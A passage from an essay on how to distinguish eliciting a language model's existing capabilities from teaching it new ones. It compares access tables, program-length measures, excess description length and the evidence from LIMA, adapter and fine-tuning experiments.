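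The background conditions include the prompt's wording, the sampling method, and the way software splits text into tokens. The model is only the function, fixed by its weights and architecture, that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. Defenders of the analysis regard this boundary between the model and the background conditions as largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness. They also say that a claim about a capability requires deciding what counts as doing the task, and on which questions.

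The analysis is less relative than an access table, because a model has a general capability if any suitable conditions bring it out. But it also allows for capabilities specific to one setting. If a perfect filter blocked all harmful answers, the model would still have the general ability to produce them, but the model and filter together would not. An evaluator studying what customers can do with a commercial chatbot would vary only the prompt. Two evaluators can therefore give different answers about the same weights without disagreeing, if they say which kind of capability they mean.

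This suggests that we could separate elicitation from learning by asking whether an intervention changes how often a model tries a task or how often it succeeds when it tries. Training on human preferences, for example, seems to reduce hate speech mainly by making a model try to produce it less often, rather than by making it worse at producing it. A few solved examples in a prompt can show the model which task to attempt. But asking a model to reason step by step makes its attempts more successful without changing any weights, and most people would call that elicitation. The proposal therefore gets at least one common case wrong, unless we compare the model's success under the best available conditions before and after training.

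We then have to decide which conditions are available. Requiring the model to try excludes prompts from which it merely repeats an answer, but not Greenblatt and colleagues' example of a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary. A model that looks up each word is trying to translate, and its output changes when the French text changes.

Fine-tuning is a harder case still, because the conditional analysis treats a fine-tuned model as a new model. Its reason is that further training differs only in degree from training a model that starts with the old one's weights. If a model shows a skill after a small amount of fine-tuning, that is indirect evidence that the original model had it. This is a reasonable way to treat the password experiments, but it leaves open how small the amount must be.

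Finally, training might work so well that no prompt could get the model to try. We would probably say that the model had lost the ability, though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One possible fix is to require that the action be practically available to the model, as measured by its probability of producing it. Someone would then have to decide how improbable an available action can be, which brings back the budget from Li and Liu's account.

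### Is an access table only a list of behaviour?

An access table, which pairs situations with the information available in them, only records what someone does if every situation has its own row. A table with a row for each prompt would reproduce a model's outputs, but it wouldn't explain them or help us predict the output for the next prompt. *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), by the philosopher Andy Egan, raises this worry, pointing out that some pairing of information with situations will always match what a person does.

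Norby's *Against fragmentation* criticises the idea that people's beliefs come in separate fragments, each active in different circumstances. If a belief is "active" whenever it guides behaviour, then saying that people act on their active beliefs means only that they act on the beliefs they act on. We could avoid this circularity by discovering the conditions under which people use their beliefs, but Norby argues that we would then no longer need the fragments.

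Elga and Rayo's requirement that tables be systematic is a partial answer. Jack's first row covers names in general, so it yields predictions about neighbours nobody has asked him about yet. Usable information is stricter, because an evaluator can choose V before seeing any results and test the fitted predictor on new cases. A family of predictors flexible enough to fit anything will tend to do badly on those cases. Conditions are also easier to specify for language models than for people. "A linear probe on the tenth layer" and "a prompt with five solved examples" describe conditions without mentioning whether the model will succeed, so it isn't trivial to say that a model gives the right answer under one and not the other. The relativist can drop fragments, as Norby recommends, and still treat knowledge as relative to such conditions.

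Another of Norby's objections, which is harder to answer, is that people often go along with things they don't believe. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, you may keep calling him that even though you know the tooth isn't gold. In that conversation you behave as if you believed it was. A language model playing a character who thinks the Earth is flat behaves similarly, and one row of its table would show the information that the Earth is flat. Elga and Rayo could reply that such a row predicts too little of the behaviour that normally goes with the belief. But that reply means that no single readout can establish what a model believes, so an evaluator has to compare several.

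### Access as a matter of processing

Andrea Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, argues that limited access comes from the way a system processes the information it has, and need not involve separate bodies of belief. His main example, taken from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they carry the information about whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on it until a third component is added to compute the exclusive-or of the two results. The machine had been missing a calculation, and nothing in it resembles a divided mind.

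Separate fragments also require too much of a person or a machine, because the probabilities in each row have to be consistent. Anyone with access to some facts in a given condition should therefore also have access to everything that follows from them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also thinks that explaining these failures requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information. He doubts that, when he makes a chess move without noticing that it leads to checkmate, he is giving some probability to an impossible situation in which the move is safe.

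Onofri's objection counts against one explanation of limited access, but not against relativity. His own definition still makes access relative to a condition and a purpose. A system has access to a piece of information in a certain condition, for the purpose of producing a certain behaviour, if it is disposed in that condition to make the behaviour depend on the information. Elga and Rayo say that access tables are neutral about the mechanism.

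His example does reveal a complication for anyone who studies a model's activations. Once the third component controls the output, the machine gives the same response to two even numbers as to two odd ones. Its output can no longer show whether the first number is even in any condition, although its first component still detects this. A researcher could read the information by probing that component, but the machine could never use it. A relativist therefore has to specify the reader as well as the method of reading.

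It also matters whether we change the machine's conditions or the machine itself. Giving a machine more time changes its conditions, while Onofri says that rewiring it to report the first number would produce a new system. Defining elicitation as a change of conditions and learning as a change of system would make all fine-tuning count as learning, because fine-tuning always changes a model's weights. That would include unlocking a password-locked model with a single example, which is one of the few cases that everyone agrees is elicitation. To classify that case correctly, we have to treat some small changes to the weights as ways of reading the old model. An access table can include a row for a single training example and another for a million, but it doesn't measure how much less the single example adds.

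## The view that the difference is one of degree, measured by program length

The third view treats the difference between elicitation and learning as a measurable quantity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how many bits someone has to add to a pretrained model for it to reach a given score on a task. If very few bits are enough, the model presumably already contained most of what the task requires.

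### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The measure is meant to make an older claim testable. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples of good answers, most of them from online forums, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers preferred the resulting chatbot's answer to GPT-4's, or saw no difference, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to the training data made the chatbot much better at conversations of several turns.

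Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

The hypothesis doesn't specify what would count against it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that models keep improving as the amount of fine-tuning data grows, and concluded that the hypothesis may oversimplify how models learn skills. A supporter can reply that the skills were already there and that 1,000 examples bring out only some of them. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines the inside of models and reports that, in some, later training reduced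 the information available at the point where the model gives its answer. It concludes that the hypothesis holds for how these models represent a text, but not for the models as a whole. Whether this refutes the original claim depends on whether "knowledge" means what a model represents or what it can use.

### Measuring a task in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace "knowledge" with a length. A task T consists of a range of possible questions, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the questions, and δ is the score it has to reach. They then define three quantities:

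C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T_δ|θ) = the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model with weights θ

I(T_δ;θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ|θ)

C is the task's complexity, and I is the amount of information the model contains about the task. To score 90% on school mathematics without a model, a program would have to include English, arithmetic and some way of planning a solution, which might take billions of bits. With a good model, the program might only have to load the model and pass it the question. The difference between the two lengths is I.

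Access to a model can never make the shortest program longer, because a program can ignore the model. Access also can't shorten the program by more than the length of the model's shortest description plus a small constant, because a program without access could include that description.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T_δ) is high and C(T_δ|θ) is low for many useful tasks. The measure also gives the expected answer in the undisputed cases. A program that unlocks a password-locked model need only be slightly longer than the password. A program that gets French out of a network with random weights would have to contain either a lot of French text or the weights of a trained model.

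### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

Supporters of the hypothesis had cited three kinds of evidence: a model can take up a new task after training on a few examples, after training a few added parameters, or with only a good prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat each as a way to write a short program.

A program that uses examples contains the examples, a script that trains the model on them, and instructions to answer the test questions with the trained model. To keep the program short, Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress the examples. Their method, arithmetic coding, stores a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the text. If the model gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 50%, the solution takes 200 bits. Without the model's predictions, each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 would take 17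 bits, and the solution would take 3,400. They compress each batch just before the model trains on it, so later batches usually take fewer bits because the model has learned from the earlier ones. Excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues use, starts from a similar count of bits.

Compressing the text this way helps with prompts that include a French-English dictionary, which were a problem for the earlier definitions. Suppose a prompt contains 5,000 word pairs. A model that can already translate French can predict most of the translations, so each might take 2 bits, while a model that can't might need 15. The list then adds 10,000 bits for the first model and 75,000 for the second. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether the dictionary is a reasonable prompt, because the number of bits it adds depends on how much of it the model could have supplied.

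A program based on added parameters contains an adapter, a set of small matrices that it adds to the model's existing weights. Each number in the adapter usually takes 16 bits. A program based on prompting stores the compressed prompt and places it before every question. In all cases, the program's length includes both the script and the stored data.

### The estimates

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried these methods with many settings, including training sets of 8 to 32,768 examples. They kept every program that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. Of these, the shortest came from prompts, the mid-length ones from small training sets, and the longest from adapters. The table lists some results for models that had completed only their first, general stage of training.

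| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | about 1.2 × 10^6 | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | 5 × 10^6 | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 2.5 × 10^7 | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | School mathematics | 5 × 10^10 | 58.4% |

Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the mathematics problems. The program that raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% is about as long as 545 characters of plain text. Much of that is overhead, since running a model with an empty prompt already takes a script of 2,952 bits. The improvement added about 1,400 bits. For comparison, the first stage of SmolLM3's training used about 32 terabytes of text.

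The team then tested versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers do after pretraining. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. For the post-trained models, increasing program length beyond about 10^4 bits hardly raised the scores. A high score that previously took megabytes or gigabytes of additions now took about a kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this reduction as what it means for post-training to elicit knowledge. They caution that the post-training data included material for both tasks they tested, which may explain part of the effect.

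The figure of 5 × 10^10 bits is suspect because it reflects how the program stored the result more than what the model lacked. SmolLM3 has three billion parameters, which take 4.8 × 10^10 bits to store at 16 bits each. The program therefore appears to contain a complete retrained copy of the model, in which case it would work just as well without access to the original. Read literally, the figure would suggest that the pretrained model contributes nothing at a score of 58.4%. However, the mathematics training set takes only about 3 × 10^7 bits, and a program that stored it and repeated the training run exactly would reach the same score while being over a thousand times shorter.

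The experiments don't show whether the rise from 58.4% to 82.8% came from elicitation or teaching. None of the programs for the pretrained SmolLM3 reached 82.8%. A program that contained the whole post-trained model would reach it, but nobody knows how much shorter a program could be and still do so.

### Why there is no threshold

Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of program lengths and scores. They do not set a length, such as 10,000 bits, below which an improvement would count as elicitation, because they see no principled way to choose one. They ask whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% would be superficial, and leave the question open.

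This also resolves part of the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues. On school mathematics, Olmo3-32B reaches 72.2% with a program of a few thousand bits and 78.4% with one of about a million, and none of the larger programs did substantially better. If they state their targets, someone aiming for 72.2% can call the adaptation superficial and someone aiming for a near-perfect score can deny it without the two disagreeing.

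A threshold of 10,000 bits, for example, would also separate interventions of 9,999 and 10,001 bits, although they add practically the same amount. With height, we avoid this problem by giving centimetres instead of arguing about who is tall. On the third view, we should likewise give the number of bits instead of arguing about whether an intervention counts as elicitation or learning. The drawback is that "did training elicit this skill or teach it?" no longer has an either-or answer. Even for the password-locked model, the answer is only a position very close to one end of the scale.

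### Bounds, languages and libraries

Task complexity is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate it for every task and score. The length of any program that works is an upper bound on the complexity, but a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining small training sets with a few added parameters, but failed. They don't know whether they failed because their estimates are nearly right or because the method was poor.

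An upper bound on program length can show that a task is easy for a model, because one short program is proof, but it can't show that a skill was absent. If an evaluator finds only long programs that make a model useful for building a weapon, her search may have missed a shorter one.

C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, is harder to estimate. For school mathematics, a program containing a copy of SmolLM3 gives an upper limit, but the hypothesis requires a lower limit, which is hard to prove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses Gregory Chaitin's theorem that, in any given formal system, there is some number L such that no proof shows that a particular string of bits needs a program longer than L bits to produce it. For typical programming languages, L is often no more than a few thousand. Producing a fixed string is a special case of a task, so we shouldn't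 expect a proof that school mathematics needs billions of bits. Without C(T_δ), nobody can calculate I(T_δ;θ) either.

This matters because Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T_δ;θ) to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier. An evaluator can't measure I(T_δ;θ), but she can compare the programs she finds for the new model with those she finds for older ones. She can also use a model with random weights as a control. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced Olmo3-7B's trained weights with random ones, the best program they found scored 1.1% on school mathematics, so the pretrained weights clearly contribute something, though nobody can say how many bits.

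The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Switching between any two general-purpose languages changes the complexity of every task by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++, which would take far more than 4,358 bits. A difference of a few thousand bits could therefore vanish or reverse in another language, while a difference between ten thousand bits and ten billion is unlikely to. Fixing the language before measuring prevents people from choosing one that suits their conclusion, but the choice is still a convention.

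Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose Python and didn't count the code of its libraries. They point out that someone could abuse this rule by putting an entire solution into a library and importing it in one line. They say they did not do this, and that their most specialised library was for arithmetic coding with language models. Their results with random weights support this, since those programs had the same libraries and still failed at mathematics. Researchers can answer this objection by fixing the list of libraries in advance and running such a control.

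### The search that found the program

None of these lengths includes the work of finding the program. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They added an adapter to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model. The adapter combines fixed random matrices in proportions set by a few trainable numbers. Reinforcement learning on 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the model's score on school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead raised it to only 83%.

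Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Another of their tests, run under different settings, supports this. The same model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers, so much of the larger gain in the first test may have come from adjusting to its format.

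The 26 bytes, or 208 bits, don't include the script, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4,358 bits for Olmo3-32B. They also don't include the training run that produced them, which went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so a checker had to mark 90,000 attempts. Similarly, a six-digit safe combination takes only 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may need a million tries to find it.

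The burglar's difficulty in finding the combination doesn't show that it contains more than 20 bits, and the difficulty of finding the adapter doesn't show that it contains more than 208. Because 208 bits can distinguish between only 2^208 adapters, the adapter can pass on at most 208 bits of what the training run discovered. Everything else the program uses has to come from the model, the script, or computation while the program runs. Program length doesn't count the search that found the adapter. This makes it a poor guide to how hard a skill is to bring out, but it is no reason to doubt that the adapter added little information. An evaluator needs to know both how much information was added and how hard it was to find, because finding the 26 bytes may take a laboratory, but anyone can use them once the laboratory has published them.

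### Short programs that run too long

A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't limit how much computation the program can use when it runs. For example, a computer can check formal proofs line by line, so a short program could search for a proof by listing every possible text in order of length and checking each one until it found a valid proof. Given enough time, this program would prove every provable theorem. C(T_δ) is therefore small even for a perfect score, and I(T_δ;θ), which can't be larger than C(T_δ), is small for every model. By this measure, even a model that proves theorems better than any mathematician contains almost no information about proving theorems.

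The problem affects every task in which a program can check its own answers. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that playing perfect chess becomes trivial if computation time doesn't count, but driving a car does not, because it is hard even to define the task precisely. Translation is similarly unaffected, because a program can't try every possible French sentence and pick the best unless it can already judge French.

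Allowing unlimited computation also distorts C(T_δ|θ). Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself, with no human examples. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, so a short program could reproduce its weights, and traditional theories of information imply that it learned almost nothing. *Absolute Zero* (2025) similarly describes a pretrained language model with seven billion parameters that trained by self-play without any outside data. A program that repeated this training would need only the training script, however much the model improved. If program length were the only measure, training of this kind could never count as teaching a model much.

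A puzzle about prime numbers shows why this result is wrong. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses why nobody could beat the record by announcing "the first prime larger than" that number. The phrase describes exactly one number, and a short program is guaranteed to find it. The paper suggests this isn't enough because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime but no comparably fast method that is sure to find the next one. So having a short description of an answer isn't enough to know the answer if working it out takes too long.

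The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that includes running time. For a string x, as *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it,

Kt(x) = the minimum of len(p) + log₂ t

over all programs p and times t such that p produces x in at most t steps. Applied to a task, the minimum would run over all programs that reach the score δ in t steps. Every doubling of the running time then costs as much as one extra bit of program.

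In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin explains the logarithm in Kt by considering a search through all possible programs. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates and therefore the search time. A search that tries candidates in order of Kt finds any solution of complexity k in roughly 2^k steps. Kt therefore includes the time needed to find a program as well as to run it, but only when the search is blind. Finding a 208-bit adapter blindly could take about 10^62 tries, whereas reinforcement learning needed 90,000. Unlike task complexity, Kt is computable, because the search can abandon any program that has run for too long.

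However, Kt penalizes running time far too little to show what a pretrained model contributes. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) recommends it as a remedy for short programs that take a million years to answer. But a million years is about 9 billion times as long as an hour, and log₂ of 9 billion is about 33, so Kt adds only 33 more bits for a program that runs for a million years than for one that runs for an hour. That difference is small compared with a script of several thousand bits.

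It works better to set a fixed time limit and count only the programs that finish within it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also uses this version. If a program has an hour for each theorem, trying every text will find only the very shortest proofs, and a good model will make the shortest successful program much shorter. Finzi and colleagues also count only programs that finish within a set time when they measure how much structure a dataset contains. The time limit meets the objection about trying everything, but in practice the estimates are still upper bounds, because there are far too many programs to test them all.

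The choice of limit is still left open, and it can change the result enormously. The program that contains a full retrained copy of SmolLM3 takes 5 × 10^10 bits but can start answering at once. The program that stores the training set takes only about 3 × 10^7 bits but has to repeat the training first. A limit of a few minutes would rule out the second program, while a limit of several days would allow it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues already make such a choice without including it in the definition. They found that ordinary file compression would shorten the stored weights by about 20%, but left it out because it added up to two hours to their experiments.

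With a time limit, how much a model contributes depends on how much computation its user has available. Li and Liu's accessible support depends on this too. An evaluator worried about someone with a single graphics card would set a low limit, and might find that the skill takes gigabytes of additions. If she is worried about a government, she would set a higher limit, and the same model might need only a few thousand bits.

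## The view that the degrees fall into two kinds, measured by information absorbed in training

On the fourth view, elicitation and learning differ in how much information a model has to take in. This is a matter of degree, but small and large amounts go with two different patterns of learning, much as water behaves very differently just below and just above 0°C. If so, there is a principled place to divide the scale, which program length did not provide.

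Donoway and colleagues look for these patterns in ordinary training records. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from the labels (the correct answers) in its training examples.

### Training as a message

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with a story about two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same pretrained model, list of questions and training instructions. Only Alice has the answers. She has trained the model on them and wants Bob to have an exact copy. Sending the trained weights could take billions of bits, so she sends him the answers and he repeats the training.

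Alice sends one answer at a time. An answer to which the model gives a probability of p takes about −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 1 in 64 takes about 6 bits. This number is also the loss that training is meant to reduce. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their models on it in the same way, so the models stay identical and the next answer usually takes fewer bits.

Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θᵢ the weights after i examples, and ℓ(θ; x, y) the loss of a model with weights θ on question x with answer y. The number of bits in the whole message is

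MDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)

where MDL stands for minimum description length. Bob can then train on the same answers as many more times as Alice did, and she doesn't have to send anything else.

Alice would need some of these bits even if Bob already had the final model, because that model can't predict every answer with certainty. If it needs L_test bits on average for a new answer of the same kind, it needs n × L_test for n of them. Subtracting this from the length of the message gives

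EDL = MDL − n × L_test

EDL is the area between the loss curve for the first pass through the data and the final test loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses nearly the same area to estimate the description length of a trained model.

### Two runs of ten examples

Suppose two models start with a loss of 6 bits per answer and finish with a test loss of 1 bit. The fast model makes all its progress on the first example, while the slow model improves by half a bit with each example.

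| Model | Bits for each of the ten answers | MDL | 10 × L_test | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Slow | 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 37.5 | 10 | 27.5 |

The models do equally well before training and equally well after it, but by this measure the slow one absorbed more than five times as much information.

Donoway and colleagues are mainly interested in how EDL changes with dataset size. To measure this, we repeat the training with fewer or more examples and use each run's final test loss. With two examples, for instance, the slow model's answers take 11.5 bits and its test loss is 5, so EDL is 11.5 − 2 × 5 = 1.5.

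| Examples | Fast model: EDL | Per example | Slow model: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 2.75 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.13 | 27.5 | 0.69 |

The fast model has nothing more to learn after its first example, so its EDL per example falls as the same 5 bits are spread over more examples. For the slow model, each new example lowers the final test loss, which also widens the gap for all the earlier examples. Its EDL per example rises until it has learned everything it can, and then falls.

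### The signatures and the evidence for them

According to Donoway and colleagues, elicitation is marked by EDL per example that falls steadily as the dataset grows, and by total EDL that is small for the size of the improvement. Teaching is marked by a large total, and EDL per example may rise at first. They report these patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The companion study, *Bits That Count*, also covers reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

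Another signature comes from training an adapter instead of the whole model. Donoway and colleagues divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters and look for the ratio at which adapters start to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning. That ratio is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and more than 1 in teaching. If a skill took 100 bits to elicit, adapters with fewer than roughly 1,000 to 10,000 parameters would start to fall behind. If it took a million bits to teach, the threshold would be below a million parameters.

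Oddly, adapters fail at a lower load when the model has less to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The threshold for teaching is close to this, so the teaching adapters may be full. The threshold for elicitation is 20 to 200 times lower, so something else must limit the elicitation adapters. Perhaps they have too few parameters to influence the right parts of the model. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for both thresholds is an open question.

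To check that EDL measures learnable structure, they shuffled the training labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected. In a test with four equally likely answers, each answer takes 2 bits to encode before training. If the labels are random, a new answer still takes at least 2 bits after training, even if the model has memorised the old ones. EDL can even be negative if memorising makes the model overconfident on new questions. The result shows that EDL doesn't count effort or memorisation as useful learning, but it has no bearing on whether there are two regimes.

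The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed what a model knew beforehand. They taught it multiplication using operator notation, then measured EDL on a target task that had previously shown the signature of teaching. The task now showed the signature of elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers know what they added, the signature evidently depends on prior knowledge. But comparing models with and without the extra training can't show whether the change is sudden or gradual. Researchers could test this by giving different models different amounts of multiplication practice and measuring the thresholds for each.

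### How much one answer can carry

To explain how a single training example can greatly improve a model, Donoway and colleagues imagine a learner who must choose among m possible rules. If one example excludes all but one rule, it resolves log₂ m bits of uncertainty. They say that even a yes-or-no answer, whose entropy is at most 1 bit, can provide this much information about the rule.

On average, it can't. The mutual information between an answer and a rule never exceeds the entropy of the answer. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 8. If the answer is "yes", it takes 3 bits to send and identifies the rule, resolving all 3 bits of uncertainty. But if the answer is "no", seven rules remain and the learner has gained only 0.19 bits. The average gain is

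(1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19) ≈ 0.54 bits

which is exactly the entropy of the answer.

The proof in Donoway and colleagues' appendix stays within this limit. In it, a single answer adds log₂ k bits to EDL, where k is the number of possible answers. Their two conditions make this equal to log₂ m, where m is the number of rules, although they say it need not be. One condition is that only one rule fits the answer the learner sees, and the other is that every possible answer fits m/k rules. Together they imply that m/k is 1. If there are eight rules, there must also be eight possible answers, and each answer takes 3 bits to send.

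One example can still carry many bits if its answer is improbable or long. A 200-token worked solution, at half a bit per token, carries 100 bits, enough to pick out one of about 10^30 possibilities.

The basic argument for elicitation also still holds. Any knowledge that a few bits of answers can't contain must have come from somewhere else, as with the 208-bit adapter. Pretraining is the obvious source, although the training questions, which EDL doesn't count, might also contribute.

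A few examples can contain a lot of information. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to recover much of the reasoning performance of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. If each solution were 5,000 tokens long and each token took half a bit, the 29 would come to 72,500 bits. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little at reasoning or got worse, even though their validation loss improved. They probably still absorbed information by EDL's standard, since they got better at predicting such solutions.

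### Is EDL the information in the model?

Alice's message encodes only answers, so it isn't obvious that the bits left after the subtraction describe the model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call it heuristic to interpret them that way. They study a quantity similar to EDL that subtracts the final model's loss on the training answers instead of its loss on new ones. They prove that, if the model fits its training answers almost perfectly, this quantity is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

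Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call the same subtraction "non-rigorous" because it doesn't provide a way to rebuild the model from the remaining bits. Their own method, which does provide one, has a student model propose texts for its own training and a stronger teacher model choose among them. The message records only the choices. Finzi and colleagues found that an estimate similar to EDL is typically several times larger than one based on this method.

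These comparisons mostly involve models that learn to generate whole texts or images, so the size of the error may differ in fine-tuning. But EDL probably overstates how much a model absorbs, so thresholds such as 0.01 bits per parameter shouldn't be taken literally. The contrast between the regimes is more reliable, as long as EDL overstates absorption in both by a similar factor.

### Training settings, formats and rewards

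The signature also depends on how the model is trained. Suppose we retrain the fast model with such a low learning rate that each example reduces the loss by only half a bit. Its losses now match the slow model's, so EDL rises from 5 to 27.5 and EDL per example increases with the size of the dataset. A skill that one example could have elicited now has the signature of teaching, although the pretrained weights are the same.

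Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm, but they consider this a feature because some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others. They advise researchers to keep the algorithm fixed when comparing models. However, a learning rate that suits one model may be much too low for another. It would be fairer to choose a set of training methods and find the lowest EDL at which any of them reaches a given test loss. The target loss is necessary because EDL is also zero when training achieves nothing. The result would then depend on the set of methods, just as usable information depends on the family of predictors.

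Output format can also make teaching look like elicitation. If every training answer begins "The answer is", a model may need many bits for that phrase in the first example and almost none in later ones. Suppose the slow model also has to learn a format that takes 10 bits in the first example and none after that. EDL per example is then 10.5 bits with one example, 5.75 with two and 3.5 with five, and it starts to rise only after the sixth. Someone who tested only datasets of up to six examples would conclude that the model already had the skill.

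Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. This works well for arithmetic, where the answer is a number. It is harder to apply when a model learns to write out its reasoning, because the intermediate steps are partly a style of answering and partly what makes the answer correct. Choosing which tokens to count would then partly decide whether the training elicited knowledge or taught a new skill.

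EDL is also defined only for supervised fine-tuning, in which every example comes with an answer. In reinforcement learning from a checkable reward, Alice may have only marks to send, and a right-or-wrong mark carries at most 1 bit. The 90,000 marks used to train the adapter with 13 trained numbers could therefore have carried at most 90,000 bits, but that limit doesn't determine the adapter's EDL. Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning requires further theory. For now, their measure can't resolve the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities.

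### Are there really two groups?

Researchers' choice of tasks and models can also produce two groups. If someone measured only six-year-olds and professional basketball players, their heights would fall into two separate groups. A model trained on much of the web and one trained only on children's stories are similarly far apart in their knowledge of arithmetic.

One of Donoway and colleagues' own formulas shows how a continuum can produce both signatures. Suppose a task involves K equally common concepts, each example illustrates one of them at random, and a model masters a concept after a single example. If mastering a concept saves Δ bits on each question about it, then after n examples

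EDL / n ≈ (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

This rises until n is about 1.79K and then falls. Suppose a researcher tries datasets of 100 to 10,000 examples. If the task has 10 concepts, the peak is at 18 examples, so she sees only the fall and calls it elicitation. If it has 1,000 concepts, the peak is at 1,790, so she sees a rise followed by a fall and calls it teaching. The task doesn't change in kind between 10 concepts and 1,000. Her verdict changes at about 56 concepts because that is where the peak passes her smallest dataset. If she had started with 10 examples, it would have changed at about 6.

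The formula also implies that we can't infer from a rise how much of the task a model is missing. If a model already knows 99% of the concepts, the curve keeps its shape but has 1% of the height. It still rises until 1.79K, because each missing concept is just as rare in the training data. In this simple case, the signature depends on how many concepts the task involves, and only the height depends on how many the model lacks.

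The degrees could still fall into two real groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. It found that models trained the same way from different random starting points can split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, while the distribution of results changes continuously with scale. Elicitation and teaching could be similar, with most cases near one end or the other but no sharp boundary between them. For comparison, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds a smooth curve when researchers vary how many randomly chosen parameters they train.

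A convincing test would need many tasks, chosen without knowing which group each is likely to fall into, and several training runs for each. If most results were close to one of two values of EDL for a given improvement, the fourth view would have good support. If they were spread evenly, the third view would be enough to explain them.

The test would also have to handle training that both elicits and teaches. For example, training on a thousand programming solutions might bring out a model's general coding skill and also teach it the function names in a library released after its pretraining. EDL averages over all the questions in the test. If knowing the names saves 5 bits on the 1% of questions that use the library, it lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits per question. The overall result could look like elicitation, although the model can now use a library it had never seen. An evaluator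 would notice this only if she measured EDL separately on the questions that use the library.

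## The view that one question should be replaced by several

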